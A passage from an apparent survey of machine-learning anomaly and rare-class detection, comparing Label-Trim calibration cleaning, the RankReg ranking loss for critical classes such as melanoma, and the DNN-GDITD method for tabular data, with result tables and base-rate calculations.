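Bashari and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as the known data, six unknown sets and a target of 1%. They compared two ways of cleaning the calibration set. One removes the lowest-scoring inputs without checking them, as many as there are unknown inputs. The other, Label-Trim, has a person check the 50 lowest-scoring inputs and removes only those that are in fact unknown. The figures are the actual false alarm rates:

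| Unknown share of the calibration set | No cleaning | Removal without checking | Label-Trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Removing inputs without checking them also discards known inputs with low scores, which pushes the false alarm rate above the target. Label-Trim kept the false alarm rate within the target and caught 17%, 52% and 79% more unknown inputs than no cleaning did. Checking 50 randomly chosen inputs and calibrating only on those caught no unknown inputs, because 50 inputs can't give a p-value below about 2%.

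### Training for a high detection rate

Training can also target the part of the ranking that matters at the chosen threshold. *Ranking Regularization for Critical Rare Classes* (Mohammadi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this for a known rare class that a system must not miss, such as melanoma. If the threshold has to catch nearly all pictures of that class, the number of false alarms depends on the pictures of that class with the lowest scores.

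Suppose two critical pictures are in places 2 and 4 in a ranking of six. Moving them to places 1 and 4 or to places 2 and 3 raises the AUROC from 62.5% to 75%. But a threshold that catches both critical pictures also flags two of the four ordinary pictures in the first case, and only one in the second.

RankReg adds the average squared rank of the critical pictures to the loss. Because the ranks are squared, two critical pictures in places 2 and 3 add less to the loss (2² + 3² = 13) than two in places 1 and 4 (1² + 4² = 17). Without squaring, both sums would be 5. A small change in the scores usually leaves the ranks unchanged, so the ordinary gradient of the ranks is almost always zero, and RankReg uses an approximation instead. It also keeps a buffer of 32 critical pictures with low scores and adds them to every training batch, because a batch might otherwise contain no critical pictures.

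The table compares RankReg with ordinary cross-entropy and with ALM, an earlier method that also tries to give critical pictures higher scores. Each CIFAR test uses one critical class and one ordinary class, with 100 times as many ordinary training pictures. The middle columns show the share of ordinary pictures flagged when the threshold catches 95% or 98% of the critical ones:

| Data | Training | 95% caught | 98% caught | AUROC |
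|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 45.0% | 56.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALM | 34.0% | 52.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | RankReg | 26.2% | 47.1% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 63.0% | 93.0% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ALM | 49.0% | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | RankReg | 42.4% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Melanoma | Cross-entropy | 45.9% | 49.8% | 85.7% |
| Melanoma | ALM | 41.8% | 49.9% | 85.6% |
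| Melanoma | RankReg | 37.9% | 49.4% | 86.8% |

On melanoma, RankReg clearly helps at a true positive rate of 95% but hardly at 98%. Mohammadi and colleagues combined it with seven other losses, and with three of them it made the result at 98% worse. The test set contains only about 117 melanomas, so the result at 98% depends on the two or three with the lowest scores.

The practical gain is also limited by the base rate, since melanomas make up 1.8% of the collection. At the 95% threshold, about one flag in 28 is correct with cross-entropy, compared with about one in 23 with RankReg.

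Wrong labels could be a particular problem for RankReg, because a harmless picture labelled as melanoma is likely to score low and stay in the buffer. But when Mohammadi and colleagues flipped up to half of the CIFAR-10 training labels, RankReg was about as robust as ALM. The method needs labelled examples of the critical class. One could try using auxiliary outliers as that class, but these experiments do not test whether RankReg would then detect new kinds of unknown input.

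### Rare classes and unknown inputs in tables

Chudasama and colleagues combine the classification of rare classes with the detection of unknown inputs, for data in tables such as payment records. Their method, DNN-GDITD, represents each class i in feature space by a centre μ_i and a spread σ_i. With d features, the distance and score of an input x are

D_i(x) = ‖f(x) − μ_i‖² / (2σ_i²) + d · log σ_i

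score_i(x) = σ_i − D_i(x)

where f(x) stands for the features. If every score is negative, the detector flags the input as unknown. Otherwise it chooses the class with the highest score.

Training adds four losses. One pulls each input towards the centre of its class, and another makes the score positive for the correct class and negative for the others. The remaining two give more weight to rare classes and difficult examples, one using the distances and the other the scores.

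A smaller spread σ_i can make the accepted region of a class larger, although Chudasama and colleagues describe σ_i as the radius of the class. With 128 features, their formula puts the boundary 1.4 from the centre when σ_i = 1 and 4.8 from it when σ_i = 0.9.

Tests of DNN-GDITD on four datasets made one class rarer by reducing its training data. With only 10% of that class left, DNN-GDITD detected unknown inputs in gas sensor readings with an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 92.4% for Deep-MCDD, an earlier method that also uses spheres, and 58.6% for the MSP. On readings from electric motors, the figures were 83.6%, 78.1% and 26.2%. DNN-GDITD recognised the rare class about as well as Deep-MCDD, so its advantage was mainly in detecting unknown inputs.

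The known classes were imbalanced in these tests, but the unknown inputs were not rare. On a collection of financial disputes, the MSP had an AUROC of 48.4%, no better than guessing, yet its AUPR for unknown inputs was 86.1%. Guessing gives an AUPR that high only when most of the test set is unknown inputs. DNN-GDITD's AUPR of 97.5% on the same data is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work when unknown inputs are rare. DNN-GDITD caught 86% of the unknown inputs at a threshold that probably accepts 85% of the known ones. At a base rate of 1%, that would mean 86 correct flags and 1,485 false alarms per 10,000 inputs, so about one flag in 18 would be correct.
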